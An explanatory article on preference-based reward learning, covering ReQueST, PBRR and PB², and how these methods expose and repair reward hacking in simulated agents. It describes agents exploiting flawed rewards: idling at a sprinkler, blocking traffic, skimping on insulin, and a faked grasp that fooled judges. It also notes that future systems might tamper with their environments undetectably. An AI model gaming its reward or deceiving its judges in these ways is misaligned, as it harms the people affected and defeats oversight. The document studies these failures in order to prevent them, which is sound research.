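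In one test task, an agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. The agent almost never touches the trap in ordinary training episodes, so a reward model fitted to those episodes learns almost nothing about it. The trained agent then has to reach the goal from new starting positions, from which it is more likely to run into the trap.

In this experiment, simulated users label single steps as good, neutral or unsafe instead of making comparisons. The results are therefore evidence about which behaviour to show a person, but not about how well comparisons work as a feedback format.

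An agent that learns by ordinary trial and error has to enter a trap to find out that it is bad. This does no harm in a simulator, but it can in the real world. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a blog post (Leike and Reddy, 2019), gives the examples of a robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that writes an embarrassing email to its user's boss.

### Inventing the behaviour to ask about

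The method is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It starts with a world model, which has one part that generates plausible starting states and another that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The program learns both parts from recordings of earlier movement, which don't have to show the task being done well.

The program then invents trajectories inside the world model. It searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

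$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the world model gives to the trajectory, and $J$ measures how useful a label for it would be. There are four versions of $J$, and each can expose a different kind of mistake.

| The search looks for | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Most disagreement within an ensemble | States where the labels so far fit several different rewards |
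| Highest predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the model rates as good |
| Lowest predicted reward | Good behaviour that the model rates as bad |
| Greatest distance from trajectories already labelled | Mistakes that all the models share in unfamiliar states |

The user labels the invented trajectories, the program refits the reward models, and the search begins again. The agent acts in the real environment only after this process ends.

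The term with $\lambda$ penalises unrealistic behaviour. Without it, the search might return a trajectory in which the dot jumps from position 3 to −50 in one step, which has a high predicted reward but is impossible. If $\lambda$ is too large, the search returns only familiar movements.

Searching for the highest predicted reward is the method that targets reward hacking. For the dot whose learned reward is −0.5 × position, the program can search for the ten-position path with the highest predicted reward before the dot moves, and it finds one that goes left past the target. Suppose a person compares this path, which has a learned return of +7.5, with one that stops at the target, which has −3, and prefers the one that stops. The model gave that answer a probability of about 1 in 36,000, so the answer strongly affects the next fit, provided the network can represent a reward that peaks at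 the target.

Training an agent on the learned reward would have led to the same path, since training also searches for high predicted reward. But here the mistake happens only in the world model. Disagreement between the networks in the ensemble might not have revealed the mistake if they had all fitted the same straight line.

Searching for behaviour with the lowest predicted reward produces examples that the agent would otherwise avoid, so the user can correct predictions that are too low.

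### What the trap task tested

By the end of training, the ReQueST reward model recognised all the unsafe states. Agents trained by the baseline methods failed 75 per cent of the time. Although the first result concerns a model's labels and the second an agent's behaviour, they suggest that the baselines had not learned where the trap was.

Reddy and colleagues found that ReQueST beat the baselines only when the agent started from new positions. In the training environment it did no better, which makes sense because an agent that rarely comes near the trap doesn't need to know about it.

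The task also left much of the method untested. The researchers wrote the rules of movement into the program instead of having it learn them, set $\lambda$ to zero, and made each query a single step. The result therefore shows what well-chosen questions can achieve with a perfect world model, but provides no evidence about learning such a model or keeping invented behaviour realistic.

Reddy and colleagues also removed each kind of query in turn. In the trap task, the results got worse only when they removed the disagreement queries. The argument for showing the highest-scoring behaviour is still sound, but this experiment doesn't support it. Removing those queries may have done no harm because each query was a single step. A program that can place the agent anywhere in a small square will soon cover the whole square by seeking disagreement, and one step is too short for a long exploit such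 as the dot's walk to the left.

### Apples near a cliff, with human judges

Matthew Rahtz, who had rebuilt the 2017 system on his own, later tested ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022). In the main task, an agent sees a simulated 3D arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples without falling off the edge. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button.

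Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, trying to stay away from the edge. Their recordings, about ten million video frames, provided the training data for the world model. Contractors then watched short clips generated by that model and drew a curve for each, showing how the reward should change from moment to moment. They drew curves for 500 clips of random movement, then for 200 clips, half optimised for the highest predicted reward and half for the lowest. Drawing the curves took ten person-hours, compared with 160 for the exploration.

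The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena. All the remaining falls during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

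Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new world model and collected new curves. The agent's safety didn't change significantly, so it could avoid falling even without examples of falls in its world model's training data. This was probably because the contractors had been told to give negative rewards near the edge as well as beyond it.

The good, neutral and unsafe labels from the trap task worked badly here. Agents trained with them barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. With the curves, it could learn from every clip in which the agent approached an apple.

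The curves were also flawed because they rewarded being close to an apple, so the best plan was to walk up to one and stay there. The researchers therefore added a programmed bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats the apple. More curves drawn under the same instructions would not have fixed this, because the contractors were giving exactly the rewards the instructions described.

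The experiment also leaves it unclear how useful the optimised clips were. Performance levelled off at about 250 curves, but the researchers measured this on a mixture of random and optimised clips.

### Repairing a reward that someone has written

ReQueST starts without a reward function, but in many tasks a designer can write one that is mostly right but has a flaw the agent will exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the written reward function and learns a correction to it from comparisons.

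In each round, the program first trains an agent on the current reward. It then collects several attempts by this agent and the same number by a reference policy, which might be an older controller or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations. A judge compares every attempt by the agent with every attempt by the reference policy. The program then fits a correction $g$, a neural network whose output it adds to the written reward at each step.

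Write $G(A)$ for the sum of the corrections along attempt $A$. Let $D^+$ be the comparisons that the original written reward ranks correctly, and $D^-$ the others. The program minimises

$$L \;+\; \lambda_1 \underset{D^+}{\text{average}}\big[G(A)^2 + G(B)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2 \underset{D^-}{\text{average}}\big[G(\text{preferred attempt})^2\big]$$

Here $L$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for the corrected reward. The second term discourages changes where the written reward already agrees with the judge. The third applies where the two disagree and discourages raising the reward of the preferred attempt, so the program mostly lowers the reward of the other one. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough evidence can override both terms.

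In the simplest of the four test tasks, a robot on a grid should water tomatoes by visiting them, but standing on a sprinkler square makes the tomatoes look watered, and the written reward counts that too. Suppose it gives 1 for each tomato and 1 for each step at the sprinkler. One attempt waters a single tomato and spends 90 steps at the sprinkler, for a written return of 91. The reference policy waters three tomatoes, for a return of 3, and the judge prefers its attempt. To make the reference attempt's return higher by 1, the correction has to change the difference by 89. Cross-entropy alone would allow either adding 89 to the reference attempt's return or subtracting 89 from the other's. The third term favours the subtraction, which takes about 1 from each step at the sprinkler. Watering tomatoes still gives the written reward, so the robot has a reason to do it.

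When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used cross-entropy alone, the program raised the reward for the squares the reference policy visited. The robot began to copy that policy and ignored tomatoes elsewhere on the grid.

| Task | What the written reward led to | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Robot stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
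| Merging traffic | Automated cars block the on-ramp to keep highway speeds high | Imitates a simple model of a human driver | 361 |
| Giving insulin | Controller saves money at the patient's expense | Imitates a few demonstrations by a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low | Imitates strategies that governments used | 6,241 |

A program made all the comparisons, picking the preferred attempt at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the true returns. It compared whole attempts, except in the insulin task, where attempts were so long that the researchers cut them into thirds.

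### How many comparisons a repair takes

After two rounds, PBRR did better than all the alternatives on three of the tasks. On the traffic task, it matched a version of the 2017 method that learned the whole reward from scratch. Two rounds took 722 comparisons for the tomato task, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. In later tests with nine runs per task, PBRR was significantly better than every alternative, at one or more points in training, on every task except traffic.

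On the tomato grid, a reward learned from scratch still failed after 1,800 comparisons. Attempts that visited more tomato squares had always been preferred, so the model learned to reward being on a tomato square, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The agent therefore stayed on one tomato square, and its performance rose and fell as new comparisons arrived.

PBRR needs fewer comparisons than learning from scratch, but still a lot for a human judge. One round of the pandemic task has 6,241 pairs, which would take five to nine hours to compare at the speed of the 2017 raters. Those raters compared very short clips, and comparing two complete lockdown histories would surely take longer. But the pairs come from only 158 attempts, so a judge could save time by ranking or scoring the attempts instead.

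Human answers might also be less reliable than the program's. In one test on the tomato grid, the researchers halved the effect of differences in return on the program's answers, so its accuracy on a pair it had answered correctly 90 per cent of the time fell to 75 per cent. PBRR then performed worse. PBRR also failed to find near-optimal behaviour when it started from a random network instead of a written reward, so it depends on the designer's reward being at least partly right.

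In a relearning test like the one McKinney and colleagues used, new agents trained on the repaired rewards reached near-optimal performance on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. With much longer training, however, the insulin agents got worse, which suggests that the repaired reward still had flaws that the shorter training hadn't exposed.

### Mistakes that a repair can miss

PBRR is good at finding behaviour that the written reward overvalues, because the agent seeks it out, but it can miss behaviour that the reward undervalues. Suppose an agent chooses once among four options, and the reference policy always chooses option Y.

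| Option | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 0 |
| X | 6 | 5 |
| Y (reference) | 4 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 9 |

The agent first chooses W. The judge prefers Y to W, so the program lowers the reward for W. The agent then chooses X, which the judge prefers to Y. The written reward also ranks X above Y, so the program changes nothing and the agent never tries Z. If Z were truly worth 1, X would be the best option and a single comparison would have repaired the reward. Comparing randomly chosen options would usually take longer, because only a pair that includes W can reveal the mistake.

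Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a guarantee that fits this example: once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the judge compares all the attempts either policy could make and answers by regret without errors, and that the fitted reward reproduces every answer. If the final policy were worse than the reference, it would lose some of these comparisons. The fitted reward would then have to rank it lower, so it couldn't be the best policy for that reward. The final policy may still not be optimal, as option Z shows. For cases like this, the researchers also describe a version that sometimes compares other pairs of policies, chosen for how uncertain the program is about them, but they didn't use it in the four main tasks.

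The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since a randomly initialised policy worked about as well in further tests. But it must behave differently from the agent. An earlier repair method that compared only the agent's own attempts got stuck on the tomato grid. The robot always headed for the sprinkler, and the comparisons favoured attempts that watered more tomatoes on the way. The reward for those tomatoes kept rising, but the robot never went near the tomatoes in the other half of the grid.

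These results come from simulators, which matters more for PBRR than for ReQueST. PBRR finds flaws in the written reward by letting the agent exploit them and then showing the outcome to the judge. In the insulin task, this means giving the simulated patient a harmful treatment. A random reference policy would be just as unacceptable outside a simulator. With real patients, PBRR would need a realistic simulator or a world model, and would then depend on that model's accuracy, as ReQueST does.

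### Several agents instead of one

Another way to get more varied comparisons is to train several agents at once. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) trained three in *PB²*. One agent maximises only the learned reward. The other two also get a bonus when a separate network can recognise which agent produced their behaviour, which rewards them for behaving differently. They receive the bonus only while their return under the learned reward is at least about 90 per cent of the first agent's. After each batch of comparisons, these two agents start again from a copy of the first agent's networks.

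The simplest test was again a goal-reaching task, in which an agent starts in one corner of a 10 × 10 square and has to reach the opposite corner. The true reward is minus the agent's distance from the goal. A program made all the comparisons. The table gives the average true return over five runs. PB² is the method with three agents. Of the single-agent methods, QPA selects the agent's latest behaviour for comparison, PEBBLE also selects older behaviour, and RUNE encourages the agent to explore where the models in an ensemble disagree.

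| Comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 | −360 |
| 6 | −141 | −285 | −156 | −205 |
| 8 | −179 | −235 | −196 | −251 |
| 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 | −147 |

Three agents helped most when there were very few comparisons, and the lead over QPA had disappeared by the tenth comparison. Many of the smaller differences are well within the variation between runs. In a maze, PB² had the lowest return of the four methods after 8 comparisons but the highest after 20.

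One example from the maze shows how variety among agents can help. After the same four comparisons, both PB² and QPA had wrongly learned to favour the upper left. QPA's single agent was still there after 20 comparisons. One of PB²'s three agents had found a better route by the twelfth comparison. The reward model learned about this route from comparisons between that agent's path and the others', and by the sixteenth comparison all three agents were taking it.

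Driss and colleagues also argue that clips from different agents are easier to tell apart. They tested this on walking and running robots with a program that answered at random when the true returns of two clips were within a set margin. With a margin of 10 per cent, a walking robot trained with PB² scored about 750, against about 400 with QPA. When the program always answered correctly, the two methods performed similarly. This suggests that PB² produced fewer pairs with nearly equal returns.

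It doesn't show that people would find the pairs easier to compare. A hopping robot and a shuffling one can look completely different but earn the same return, in which case the program would choose at random while a person might have a clear preference. Two clips can also look alike but have different returns. Measuring this would require showing people the pairs and checking how consistently they answer.

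The extra agents also add computing time. Training took about 20 minutes instead of 5 on the navigation tasks, and 7 to 21 hours instead of 30 minutes to 2 hours on the walking and running tasks. The agents trained one after another, so training them in parallel could shorten this. The extra computing time may still be worthwhile if it saves a person's time.

### What the person has to recognise

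Choosing pairs by disagreement had already done worse than random choice on some of the 2017 tasks. It did worse again in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), by a wide margin on two of twelve tasks, one of them a large maze. The labels in those tests were also synthetic. When people give the labels, the choice of pair can also affect what they notice. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) therefore adds attention weights to the Bradley–Terry formula, one for each feature in each comparison. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the feature, so their answer provides no evidence about its value. In the trap task, a person who attends only to the distance from the goal may prefer a path through the trap. With a weight of zero on the trap, that preference would not count as evidence that the trap is harmless. However, the robot has to assume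 which features the person attends to, and that assumption could be wrong.

Some dangers are also hard to show in advance. Rahtz and colleagues point out that their method relies to some extent on nearly unsafe states, like the ground near the cliff. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor encounters hardly any such states, because the cup is safe until it slips. One could train the world model on dropped plastic cups and hope that it generalises to porcelain.

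The person also has to recognise bad behaviour. A search for the highest predicted reward would probably have found the 2017 robot hand's false grasp before the hand moved, but the same people, watching from the same angle, would have approved of it again. PBRR has the same weakness, since a judge who mistakes hovering for grasping may prefer it to a reference policy that really grasps the object but sometimes drops it. In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues thought people could recognise unsafe states in the tasks of practical interest at the time, but expected that future systems might tamper with their environment in ways that people can't recognise.
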